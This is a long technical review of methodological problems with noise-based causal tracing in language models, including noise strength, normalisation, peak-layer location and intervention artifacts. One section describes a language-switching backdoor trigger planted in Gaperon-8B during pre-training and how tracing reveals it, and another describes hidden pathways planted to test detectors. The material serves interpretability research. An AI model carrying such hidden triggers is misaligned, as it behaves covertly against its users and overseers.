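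Garg and Beck copied clean hidden states into the run on the damaged input, much as in causal tracing. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, restoring a state at a damaged position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the last position. The pretrained models showed the same order, at depths that varied with the task.

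This pattern is weak evidence of repair, because almost any damage to an input would produce it. At the input, the two runs differ only at the damaged positions, and at the output, the model computes its answer from the last position alone. Garg and Beck also averaged the absolute size of the changes, so a restoration that hurts the answer counts as much as one that helps.

Their comparison of successes and failures is more informative. In the larger of the small models, when the answer was still correct after the damage, the hidden state at the last position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its clean counterpart through all the layers. When the answer was wrong, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. They also moved the hidden state in steps from its clean value to its damaged value. Over the first quarter of the distance, the answer's logit changed almost in proportion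 to the distance moved. Over the full distance, the deviation from proportionality was several times larger in the failed cases than in the successful ones.

If Gaussian noise behaves in the same way, early layers could correct a mildly noised subject representation, and later layers would then recall the fact almost normally. The noised embedding has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.71 with the clean one at *k* = 1 but only 0.32 at *k* = 3, which may be too far for the model to correct. There would be little to restore at *k* = 1, and the total effect would rise sharply once the correction began to fail, which matches the shape of Lu and colleagues' curve.

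However, Garg and Beck corrupted the text instead of adding Gaussian noise. They deleted words, replaced them, misspelled them and inserted distracting sentences, and for the pretrained models they restored hidden states only after replacements and misspellings. These inputs consist of ordinary tokens, whose embeddings the model processed in training. The undamaged part of the prompt is also often enough to work out the answer, as when one number is missing from an arithmetic sequence. A factual prompt with a noised subject contains no other copy of the name, so the model would have to recover it from the noised vectors.

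Their cosine measurement would be easy to repeat with noised subjects. If repair explains the weak effects at *k* = 1, the hidden states at the subject's tokens should move closer to their clean values over the first few layers at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 3.

### Too few draws of noise

Lu and colleagues drew noise once per fact, while Meng and colleagues drew it ten times. The single draw is a weakness because a fact can lose its answer under one draw and keep it under another. This matters less for averages over many facts, because the 128 facts have 128 different draws. Lu and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling facts, which captures the variation between draws as well as between facts. The single draw matters more for results about individual facts, such as the share of facts with a positive restoration effect.

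They also used the same noise draw to decide whether a fact was eligible and to measure its effects. To be eligible, a fact needed a clean logit difference of at least 1.0 and a drop of at least 0.5 under the noise. A fact might lose 0.4 on average, but anywhere from 0 to 0.8 depending on the draw. It enters the sample only when its draw causes a drop of at least 0.5, and that same drop then counts toward the total effect. The average total effect is therefore somewhat too high, which could make the normalised effect too low. Choosing facts with one draw and measuring them with another would remove this bias.

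The sweep probably has the same problem at every noise level. Its result at *k* = 3 (0.459) is so close to the main experiment's (0.463) that Lu and colleagues almost certainly reused the same random draws. If they also reused them at the other levels, the sweep only scaled one noise vector per token without changing its direction.

### Dropping the facts that noise barely affects

Filtering facts by the size of the drop can distort comparisons between values of *k*. At *k* = 1 the average drop was 1.26, and many facts probably lost less than 0.5. Reapplying the filter at *k* = 1 would remove those facts and make weak noise look more effective than it is. Results at different noise levels would also describe different sets of facts.

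Lu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the same 128 facts throughout. However, all of these facts had already responded to noise of *k* = 3, so the curve may look different for facts that noise disrupts less. To check how much the thresholds matter at *k* = 3, they halved both and collected 512 facts per model. In Qwen3, restoring the selected layer then recovered 0.833 on the validation facts, compared with 0.901 under the stricter filter, and the intervals overlap widely. This suggests that the exact threshold matters little, but it doesn't show what would happen without any filter on the drop.

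Meng and colleagues selected facts only by whether GPT-2 XL knew them. Their total effect of 18.6 points therefore includes facts that the noise barely affected and is not directly comparable with an average over facts that passed a filter like Lu and colleagues'.

### Dividing by a number close to zero

Normalising removes much of the dependence on *k*, at least in the Qwen3 sweep, but it becomes unstable when the noise does little. *Trust, but Don't Verify* gives a clear case. The researchers asked Qwen 32B for a numerical estimate and scored it by the average first digit that the model would produce, weighted by the digits' probabilities. They computed the recovery at each layer as:

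recovery = (restored digit − noised digit) / (clean digit − noised digit)

Suppose the clean average is 7.0 and restoring some layer gives 7.2. If the noise lowered the average to 4.0, the recovery is 3.2 / 3.0, or 1.07. If the noise lowered it only to 6.9, the recovery is 0.3 / 0.1, or 3. If the noise raised it slightly, to 7.05, the recovery is 0.15 / −0.05, or −3. The restored value is the same in all three cases, but a difference of only 0.15 in the noised average, from 6.9 to 7.05, changes the recovery from 3 to −3.

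In that study the problem was worst for estimates of the return on advertising, where some conditions produced extreme recovery values. The researchers capped the curves, which limits how far one extreme case can shift an average, but the capped cases are still included in the average, and their signs may be meaningless. The score itself may be part of the cause. Noise that changes an estimate from 75 to 72 doesn't change the first digit, so the denominator can be close to zero even though the noise had an effect.

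Dividing the mean restoration effect by the mean total effect is safer than averaging the ratios for individual facts. It still fails if the mean total effect is close to zero, as it seems to have been when Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation.

Strong corruption can cause the reverse problem when the score divides by the corrupted probability instead of the total effect. Zhang and Nanda came across this when they tested a score from earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, which includes the term:

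(P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / P(corrupted)

This term divides the rise in probability by the starting probability, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as 9, while a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 1. Corrupting the prompts by swapping in other numbers left the correct answer with a tiny probability, which produced an extremely sharp peak in the score. Gaussian noise of *k* = 3 exaggerated the score much less, because it usually left the correct answer with a probability well above zero.

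## Whether noise strength moves the peak layer

Stronger noise increases the restoration effect until the total effect levels off, but it does not necessarily move the peak layer. If a change in noise multiplied every layer's average effect by the same number, the peak would stay at the same layer. The peak moves only when the noise changes some layers' effects by a larger factor than others'.

For many uses of causal tracing, the position of the peak matters more than its height. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in the same paper as ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting the weights of a single MLP module. They applied ROME at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because the MLP effect in their traces was centred there. If their noise had put the centre at layer 10, they would presumably have edited a different module.

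Few experiments directly test whether noise strength moves the peak layer. Lu and colleagues varied the noise but kept the layer fixed, and most other researchers used one noise level throughout.

### Uniform noise and matched noise in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues plotted the average restoration effect by layer for their two alternative kinds of noise, uniform noise and Gaussian noise matched to the embeddings' mean and covariance. They plotted hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs separately.

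They comment only on the height of the curves in these plots, which was lower than with the usual noise in both cases, and name no peak layer for either. They would probably have mentioned a peak in the last few layers, because it would have contradicted their main claim about the middle layers. A shift of three or four layers would not have contradicted that claim, and nothing they wrote rules one out.

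The uniform variant also tests weaker noise, since its standard deviation is only 1.73σ. The shape of the distribution should hardly matter, because a layer mostly responds to weighted sums over all 1,600 coordinates, and a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. The comparison is therefore roughly between *k* = 1.73 and *k* = 3. At *k* = 1.73, the noised embedding is about twice as long as the clean one and has a cosine of 0.5 with it.

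The matched variant is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on whether Meng and colleagues added the noise to the embedding or replaced the embedding with it. If they added it, the noise also shifted every subject token by the average embedding, since its mean is not zero. If they replaced the embedding, a stable peak would be stronger evidence, because the peak would have stayed at the same layer when both the kind and the strength of corruption changed.

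The main formula adds the noise, and the appendix changes only the distribution it is drawn from, so addition is the more natural reading. The mean is slight evidence against that reading, because additive noise usually has a mean of zero, and matching the mean of real embeddings makes more sense for a vector that replaces one. The front page of the code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, points to a demonstration notebook but doesn't describe the noise variants.

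When Meng and colleagues also noised the token after the subject, the strong MLP effects still appeared at the last subject token, even though it was no longer the last noised token. This supports their choice of token, but they don't say whether the peak stayed at the same layer.

### How precisely the 2022 traces locate the peak

A single peak layer suggests more precision than the data have. In Meng and colleagues' results, the hidden-state effect peaks at layer 15, counting from 0. The MLP effect peaks at the window labelled 17, which covers layers 13 to 22, and they chose layer 18 for editing as the centre of that effect. Their 95% confidence intervals separate the peak from layers where the effect is small, which is much easier than separating it from neighbouring layers.

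Suppose layers 15 and 17 have average effects of 8.7 and 8.4 points, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 8 points across facts. With 1,000 facts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.25 points, and a new sample would reverse the order of the layers about one time in eight. With 128 facts, it would do so about one time in three. An experimenter comparing noise levels should use the same facts at each level and shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a peak shift of one or two layers.

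### Noise sweeps in other models

No published study seems to report how the peak layer for factual recall, averaged over many facts, changes with noise strength. The closest experiments used other kinds of models.

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) applies causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers added noise to the image embeddings, varying the noise factor from 0.1 to 30 on 200 examples with ten runs each. At each setting, they averaged the answer's score over every restored layer and token. They used these averages to choose a factor of 5, which avoided noise so weak that restoration is trivial or so strong that it is impossible.

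An average over all layers doesn't show where the peak is. The researchers also drew layer-by-layer maps for two example questions, and in the part of BLIP that reads the question, only the final layer mattered much. They suggest that the image may play no role before that layer. Maps at noise factors of 1 and 20 would have shown whether this finding depends on noise strength.

A sweep can also fail because all its noise levels do the same damage. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collider. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the particles' momenta at scales from 0.05 to 2.0 standard deviations, and in one version they kept the noised momenta physically valid. At every scale, the model became very confident that the jets came from ordinary quarks and gluons.

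A fortyfold range of noise thus gave nearly the same corrupted baseline. The researchers attribute this to the lack of varied inputs in training, and suspect that other physics models trained on tightly clustered data behave the same way. Even if they had plotted a layer curve at each scale and found a constant peak, that would not have shown where the peak falls under weaker corruption. Language models seem to respond more gradually, at least judging by how the total effect grows between *k* = 1 and *k* = 4 in Qwen3, so a sweep over that range should be informative.

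*Trust, but Don't Verify* has the opposite limitation. The researchers got full curves by restoring states at all 64 layers and in seven stretches of the prompt, but only at *k* = 3.

Testing whether noise strength moves the peak layer would take little compute on GPT-2 XL. For each strength, restoring the last subject token at each of 48 layers, for 1,000 facts and ten draws of noise, takes 480,000 runs on short prompts. Scaling the same draws up and down would ensure that only the strength changed.

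### How the peak can move when each layer's share is fixed

Stronger noise can move the peak even if every layer goes on recovering the same share of what the noise removed. This can happen because researchers usually average probabilities, and probability does not rise evenly with the logit difference. For an invented fact with only two possible answers and a logit difference of *D*, the probability of the correct answer is the logistic function:

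P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*))

In an example with two such facts, the model is confident of fact A, with a clean logit difference of 4 (a probability of 98.2%), and undecided about fact B, with a clean logit difference of 0. For fact A, restoring layer X returns 50% of the logit difference that the noise removed, and restoring layer Y returns 30%. For fact B, restoring X returns 30% and restoring Y returns 50%.

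If the noise lowers both logit differences by 2, fact A's drops from 4 to 2. Restoring X then recovers half of the loss, which brings the logit difference to 3. The table gives the probabilities for this case and for noise that lowers both logit differences by 8.

| Drop in logit difference | Fact | After the noise | After restoring X | After restoring Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 88.1% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
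| 2 | B | 11.9% | 19.8% | 26.9% |
| 8 | A | 1.8% | 50.0% | 16.8% |
| 8 | B | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

With the weaker noise, the average gain in probability is 0.075 at X and 0.100 at Y, so the peak is at Y. With the stronger noise, it is 0.243 at X and 0.084 at Y, so the peak is at X. The peak moves from Y to X at a drop of about 3.3.

Under weak noise, fact A's probability stays near the top of its range, where a higher logit adds little. Fact B has more room to gain and recovers best at Y, so the average follows B. Under strong noise, B's logit falls so far that recovering even half of the loss leaves its probability near zero, while A's probability is in the range where it rises most steeply with the logit. The average then follows A instead.

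Scoring by logit difference removes the shift in the peak layer. Layers X and Y each recover 40% of the average drop at both noise levels, so they tie.

Normalising the probabilities is less reliable. Dividing the mean restoration effect by the mean total effect uses the same denominator for every layer, so the peak still moves from Y to X. Averaging each fact's own ratio gives X 46% and Y 44% under the weaker noise, and X 25% and Y 10% under the stronger. The peak then stays at X, but X's lead comes from the probability scale, since the two layers tie in logits. If weak noise raises a fact's score, the denominator is negative, and the layer with the largest restoration effect for that fact gets the lowest ratio.

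The shift in this example depends on confident and uncertain facts recovering best at different layers. If every fact recovered most at the same layer, that layer would also give every fact its largest gain in probability, because the logistic function always rises. The average gain would then peak at that layer for any noise strength.

Real facts peak at different layers, as Meng and colleagues found when they took the best layer for each prompt. For some subjects the last token is hardly involved. In "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" triggers the decisive recall of the manufacturer, and in "Mitsubishi Electric", "Mitsubishi" matters much more than "Electric". Such facts add a flat or even negative curve to the average at the last subject token.

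Subject length could also move the peak, whichever score is used. When the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding undoes all the corruption, so the normalised effect is 1 before the first layer. The effect will usually fall when the state is restored at later layers, because later tokens have already read from the noised state. When the subject has several tokens, restoring the last one's embedding leaves the others noised, and the effect can grow over the early layers as the clean state comes to include information from the rest of the name.

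The average curve mixes facts about subjects with short and long names. If strong noise breaks recall for short names that survived weaker noise, those names get more weight in the average and the peak moves towards the early layers. For long names, strong noise may move the peak later, because the model still has to read the rest of the name after a clean state is restored at an early layer, and stronger noise makes that harder. Tracing short and long subjects separately would show which effect matters.

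### Whether confident facts peak at other layers

The example with facts A and B requires the position of the peak to depend on the model's confidence, and Park and Jo tested whether it does. They compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary next-token models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using *k* = 3 noise throughout. From 1,209 facts, they kept those that each clean model answered correctly and split them into thirds by the clean probability of the answer.

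In every third and every model, the effect peaked in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. The height of the peak did change with confidence:

| Model | Clean probabilities dividing the thirds | Peak effect, lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.60 and 0.91 | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 and 0.59 | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
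| LLaDA-8B | 0.41 and 0.70 | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream-7B | 0.28 and 0.57 | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

Park and Jo conclude that confidence changes the strength of the effect but not the layer where it peaks. The strength doesn't rise steadily with confidence, since in three of the four models the peak effect is weakest for the middle third of facts by confidence. If their conclusion is right, changing the noise can't move the average peak layer very far just by giving more weight to confident or uncertain facts.

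However, they describe the place as a range of layers and give no separate peak layer for each third, so a shift within that range would not show. Such a shift could matter in practice. When Park and Jo searched for the best four adjacent layers to edit, they found layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA and 7 to 10 in Qwen, and both ranges could be called early-to-middle. They also never changed the noise strength, so their check does not test whether stronger noise alters how much each layer can recover.

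Some evidence comes from two methods that involve no noise, applied to the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. One estimates the influence of each MLP output on the answer from gradients. The other sets the MLP outputs in ten-layer windows to zero and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. Both methods gave the largest effects in the early-to-middle layers. Their rank correlations with causal tracing across layers were 0.90 for gradients and 0.95 for zeroing in LLaDA, and 0.98 for both in Dream.

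This makes it unlikely that noise of *k* = 3 created the whole early region in these models, but it is weaker evidence about the exact peak layer. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, which smooths the curves, and two such curves that rise early and then decline will have a high rank correlation even if their peaks are a few layers apart.

### Why comparisons between models need matched total effects

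Using the same *k* in two models does not make their peak layers comparable. Suppose two models both recover facts A and B in the shares given above, but noise of *k* = 3 lowers the logit differences by 2 in one model and by 8 in the other. The average total effects are then 24 and 73 percentage points. An experimenter scoring by probability would find the peak at Y in the first model and at X in the second, and might conclude that the models recall facts in different places.

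Researchers set *k* by the spread of the embeddings, which is a poor guide to how much damage the noise does. When Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, dropping those where the larger models gave a different answer. In these and two smaller GPT-2 models, they found strong MLP effects at the last subject token, but the effects peaked at different layers. Some of that variation must come from depth, since GPT-J has 28 layers, GPT-NeoX 44 and GPT-2 XL 48. Without matched total effects, we can't tell how much comes from differences in how badly the noise damaged each model.

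The same doubt applies to a case in which the peak moved to a different token. Park and Jo traced three more pairs of models with the same procedure. The effect was strongest at the last subject token in five of the six models, but at the first subject token in DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model built from GPT-2 medium. The retraining may have changed how the model recalls facts, or the same *k* may have damaged DiffuGPT-m and GPT-2 medium differently.

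Park and Jo did match their four main models on one relevant quantity, the clean probability. LLaDA's peak was much lower than LLaMA's, and fewer of its facts had a high clean probability. Among the traced facts with a clean probability of at least 0.1, 56 of 548 were above 0.9 in LLaDA, compared with 283 of 835 in LLaMA. In one version of the paper, they attributed the lower peak to this difference. In the version with the matched comparison, they sorted facts by clean probability into bins 0.1 wide and compared the models within each bin.

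The gap between the autoregressive and diffusion models remained in every bin of clean probability. For facts with a clean probability between 0.4 and 0.5, the peak effect was 78% in LLaMA and 14% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen and 35% in Dream. Above 0.9 the gaps were smaller, with 86% in LLaMA and 49% in LLaDA, and 93% in Qwen and 67% in Dream. Park and Jo now conclude that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

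That comparison rules out clean confidence as the main explanation, but it doesn't match how far the noise lowers the probability. Two facts that both start at 45% can fall to 1% in one model and 30% in another. Matching only the total effect, the drop in probability, isn't enough either. A fact that falls from 98% to 74% loses about 2.8 logits, while one that falls from 50% to 26% loses about 1.0, although both lose 24 points. Matching both the clean probability and the total effect gives the facts the same starting and final probabilities, so the probability scale affects both models in the same way.

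To damage two models equally, the experimenter would have to adjust *k* separately for each. If one model needs *k* = 2 and the other *k* = 5, the second receives a much stranger input, and a difference in peak layers could come from that. Using the same *k* for both and scoring by normalised logit difference avoids the problem with the probability scale, but the noise still damages the models by different amounts. A gap between their peak layers is more convincing if it appears under both procedures.

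## How noised embeddings disturb the model's internal computation

Noise of *k* = 3 leaves a token identifiable, so most of the damage must come from how the layers process the noised vector. This processing starts with a rescaling step before every module.

### What normalisation does to a noised embedding

Each attention and MLP module in GPT-2 reads a normalised copy of a token's hidden state. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula, known as LayerNorm:

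normalised state = γ × (state − *m*) / *s* + β

Here *m* is the mean of the state's coordinates, *s* is their standard deviation, and γ and β are values the model learned in training. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

At *k* = 3, the noise makes *s* about 3.2 times larger. Dividing by *s* returns the vector to its usual length but shrinks the clean embedding inside it to about a third of its usual size, and noise makes up the rest. GPT-2's position embedding shrinks by the same factor, so the first layer also gets a weaker signal of where the token is in the prompt.

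A single MLP neuron responds to only one direction in the embedding space, whereas a decoder can compare all 1,600 coordinates with known embeddings. Suppose a neuron fires when its input has at least 3 units of some property, such as belonging to the name of a building. Most tokens have between −1 and 1 units, and the tokens it should respond to have 4. After noising and normalisation, a token that had 4 units has about 1.3, give or take 0.95, so the neuron fires for it only about one time in thirty.

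The noise also stays in the hidden state after the first module has read it. Each module reads a normalised copy of this state but adds its output to the original, which is still about three times too long. When the next module normalises the sum, the previous module's output shrinks along with the clean embedding. This effect fades as the layers add more to the state, at a rate that depends on how large their outputs are.

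Even on ordinary text, *s* has a large influence. Baroni and colleagues measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 small contributes directly to the logit of the correct next token, and compared this with an estimate that holds *s* fixed. The estimate was off by 49% of the average effect. They also note that *s* makes each component affect almost every later one.

Their main experiment could help test how much of the noise damage comes from normalisation. They replaced *s* with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2 and then fine-tuned the models, which raised GPT-2 XL's validation loss by only about 0.03. Causal tracing on this model would show what noise does when the clean embedding keeps its full size, though the results might be erratic. On one unfiltered dataset, a few extreme sequences raised the modified GPT-2 XL's average loss to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The problem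 disappeared when the researchers removed text with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, so normalisation may limit the damage from unfamiliar inputs.

### What the early attention heads receive

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. The head exponentiates each of these scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get attention weights that sum to 1. It then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

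Queries and keys are both linear functions of normalised states, so noise shrinks the meaningful part of the attention score. At *k* = 3, that part falls to about 0.32 of its usual size if one of the two tokens is noised, and to about 0.1 (0.32 × 0.32) if both are. If a head normally scores the right token 5 points above another, it gives the right token 148 times as much weight. That ratio falls to about 5 with one noised token and about 1.6 with two. The noise also adds random terms to the scores, so the head may attend strongly to a token for reasons unrelated to the text.

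Most subject names have several tokens, and causal tracing usually adds noise to all of them. To represent "The Space Needle" at its last token, "le", attention heads in the early layers have to move information there from "Need" and "Space". To do this they compare noised tokens with each other, though they were trained only on embeddings without noise.

### Why one restored state can mislead

The effect of restoring a state depends on the noised states around it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this from causal mediation theory. The effect that activation patching assigns to one component includes interaction effects, which reflect how much that component's influence depends on the states of the others.

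Take an invented model in which the logit of the correct answer depends on two states, *x* and *y*, each equal to 1 when clean and 0 when noised:

logit = *x* + *y* + 2*xy*

The clean logit is 4 and the noised logit is 0. Restoring *x* alone raises the logit to 1, a normalised effect of 25%. Noising *x* alone in an otherwise clean run would cut the logit from 4 to 1, a loss of 75%. Restoration understates the effect of *x* because most of that effect requires *y* to be clean too.

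The opposite happens if the formula is 3*x* + 3*y* − 2*xy*. The clean logit is again 4, but restoring *x* alone now recovers 75% of it, whereas noising *x* alone removes only 25%, because *y* can largely substitute for *x*. Restoration therefore overstates how much the clean model depends on *x*.

Attention can make a restored token seem more or less important than it is. Suppose a head at the end of a seven-token prompt gives two subject tokens a score of 3 and the other five a score of 0. Each subject token gets 44% of the attention. If noise lowers one subject token's score to 0 and the experimenter restores the other, the restored token gets 77%, so its information reaches the end of the prompt more strongly than in the clean run. If noise instead raises the unrestored token's score, the restored token gets less attention than usual. A clean state can also appear important because it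 displaces misleading signals that the noise created, an effect called spoofing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interaction effects grow with the distance between the clean and patched states, and are negligible when the model responds almost linearly between the two. Noise of *k* = 3 moves an embedding by three times its own length, while swapping in an unrelated token's embedding of equal length moves it by about 1.4 times. After normalisation the order reverses, because the noised embedding is only about 1.2 lengths from the clean one and the swapped embedding is still 1.4 away. Modules read the normalised version, so distance alone probably doesn't explain why noise would be more disruptive than a real token. Unlike the noised embedding, the swapped one is an input that the layers processed in training.

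The linearity condition may matter more, since the models that Garg and Beck studied responded least linearly to damaged text where they gave wrong answers. When they fine-tuned the larger of their small models on moderately corrupted sequences, its response became more linear, and the corruption rate at which it still got half its answers right rose from 40% to 90%. If Gaussian noise behaves the same way, experimenters who keep only the facts that the model stops recalling under noise, as Lu and colleagues did, may be selecting the facts with the largest interaction effects.

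### Attention heads that choose between two names

The most detailed evidence that noise disrupts attention comes from indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary".

Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier mapped how GPT-2 small does this. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads then use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

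Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts to compare adding the usual noise to the second "John" and replacing that name with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the noise can affect the name movers only through the second "John" and the words after it.

| | Clean prompt | Noise on the second "John" | Second "John" replaced by "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
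| Name movers' attention to the right name | 0.58 | 0.26 | Pattern preserved, with the names' roles exchanged |
| Name movers' attention to the wrong name | Not reported | 0.21 | Same |
| Logit difference after restoring the four steering heads | – | 0.49 | 1.04 |

The attention weights alone don't establish Zhang and Nanda's conclusion that noise disrupts the name movers as well as removing information. Name movers that still worked but lacked information about which name was repeated would also have to split their attention between the two names. A prompt in which a third person gives the book would be a useful control. If the name movers also divided their attention almost evenly there, the split under noise would not be evidence of disruption.

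The restoration result is harder to explain by missing information. If the noise had removed only information about which name is repeated, restoring the steering heads should have returned the logit difference to its clean value, a score of 1, as it did under replacement. Under noise, the score reached only about 0.5, and the name movers' attention stayed abnormal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that more corrupted information reaches the name movers by other routes.

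That information does not necessarily show that noise disrupted the model's internal mechanisms, however. "John" and "Mary" are both first names, so replacing one with the other changes little apart from which name is repeated. Noise also hides that the giver is a person, which the model may use to predict that the next word is a name. Losing this cue could account for part of the missing half.

Head 10 in the first layer (0.10) attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps signal that the name is repeated. Under noise, restoring this head's clean output made the right answer less likely, so an experimenter would classify the head as harmful. The effect on the logit difference was also negative, but smaller. With replacement instead of noise, the head had no such negative effect.

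Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts this head because the head reads the noised embedding directly, and they found that its attention to the first "John" largely disappears. Restoring the head's clean output ought to help, so the harm must arise when later modules combine that output with a noised state, a mixture that did not occur in training.

In their search for important heads, they counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Noise and replacement detected different sets of heads. With probability as the metric, noise detected two of the four steering heads and replacement detected three. Noise gave one head's effect the wrong sign, but every head that either method detected belongs to the known circuit.

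Zhang and Nanda call all this "tentative evidence" and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. The evidence comes from a 124-million-parameter model and a task whose prompt contains the answer, whereas in factual recall the answer has to come from the model's weights.

### Noise against neutral words in an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Francis Kulumba and colleagues made a similar comparison in a much larger model, Gaperon-8B. During pre-training, its developers planted a trigger that makes the model switch from English to French when a prompt ends with a particular three-word Latin phrase.

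Kulumba and colleagues used the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens as their score. They corrupted the phrase's nine tokens by either overwriting their embeddings with noise of one standard deviation or replacing them with the embeddings of random common words such as "the" and "of". They then restored the clean hidden state at the last token, on 30 prompts with five random draws each.

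Both corruptions remove the tokens' identity and leave vectors of roughly ordinary length, so they differ mainly in whether the replacement vectors appeared in training. Comparing them therefore tests the effect of unfamiliar vectors more cleanly than most comparisons.

With noise, the model produced degenerate text, including repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags, in 6 of 10 test cases. But the ninth token of the phrase is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and the researchers note that corrupting it by any method can produce nonsense. The noised subject usually comes earlier in a factual prompt, and GPT-2 XL still predicted names of cities in Arora's run.

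Recovery at layer 3 was 1% under noise and 47% under neutral words, while at layers 7, 15 and 31 it differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two corruptions. Different baselines can't account for the gap at layer 3. The median score was about 5.5 for the clean prompts, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, so restoring layer 3 raised the score by roughly 0.06 under noise and 3.7 under neutral words.

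Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to layers 4 to 7, where attention heads carry information from the rest of the phrase to the last token. With noise, these heads receive incoherent inputs, and what they add destroys the clean state from layer 3. With neutral words, they receive ordinary inputs. By layer 7 the last token already contains the necessary information, so the corruption hardly matters. Noise therefore hid almost all of the early state's role, but the results for later layers held up.

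They conclude that the structure of their findings, including the steepest rise in recovery around layers 4 and 5, doesn't depend on which corruption they use. The 47% at layer 3 fits poorly with that. If nearly half of the effect is already present at layer 3, the midpoint of the curve is probably one or two layers earlier under neutral words than under noise. They compared the corruptions at only five layers, too few to locate the midpoint.

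The test used one planted behaviour and noise that replaces the embedding. Adding noise of *k* = 3 to the embedding instead could disturb the early layers more or less.

### Harmless and harmful departures from normal states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, offer a theory of when unnatural internal states matter. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce, and show that interventions can easily create one. For example, if a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one natural state, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its center.

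Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the model. For example, a layer that multiplies its input *h* by a weight matrix *W* gives the same output for *h* + *v* as for *h* whenever *Wv* = 0. Grant and colleagues call harmful divergence "pernicious". It activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the intervention.

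In one constructed example, a network with three hidden units answers "class A" if any unit is active. Natural inputs of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and inputs of class B activate none. Shifting a class B state by the average difference between the classes makes the network answer "class A". For one of the two class B inputs, though, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

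Such damage can also change the output on only some prompts. In an extended version of the example, the same intervention gives "class A" when another variable is below 0.75 and a third answer, "class C", when it is above 0.75. Without the intervention, the model gives "class C" only when that variable exceeds 1. Testing only prompts where the variable is below 0.75 would miss the change.

Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the claim. If an experimenter claims only that a state is enough to change the answer, the route may not matter. But causal tracing is usually used to claim that the restored state is part of how the model normally recalls the fact, and a hidden pathway would undermine that claim.

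Embedding noise affects a module even in directions that its weight matrix *W* ignores, because normalisation comes before *W*. The noise increases the normalisation scale *s*, which shrinks everything else the module reads. Only a noise component that is equal in all coordinates has no effect, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean.

Grant and colleagues found divergence in all three methods they measured, including adding average differences between groups of states, but they didn't test Gaussian noise on inputs. Those three methods make the altered state itself unnatural, whereas causal tracing inserts a natural state into unnatural surroundings. Any hidden pathway in causal tracing would therefore have to come from that combination or from the noised states themselves.

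### Looking for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested a state's distance from normal states as a signal of harmful cases and found it unreliable. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software tool that uses this signal, flagging a patch as pernicious when the state is far from normal and the effect is large.

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. They then tested how well different measures identify interventions that gave the expected answer through a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended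 to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the activation range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, forced the neurons to stay within it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. This identified most of the planted pathways that drove individual neurons out of range, but did much worse when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

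In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, and none of those that copied a whole hidden state did. This is reassuring for patching between two ordinary prompts, but it provides little evidence about causal tracing with noise, because Liu and Chen always started from an undamaged prompt. Their check would also have missed nearly all pathways in which only the combination of activations was unusual.

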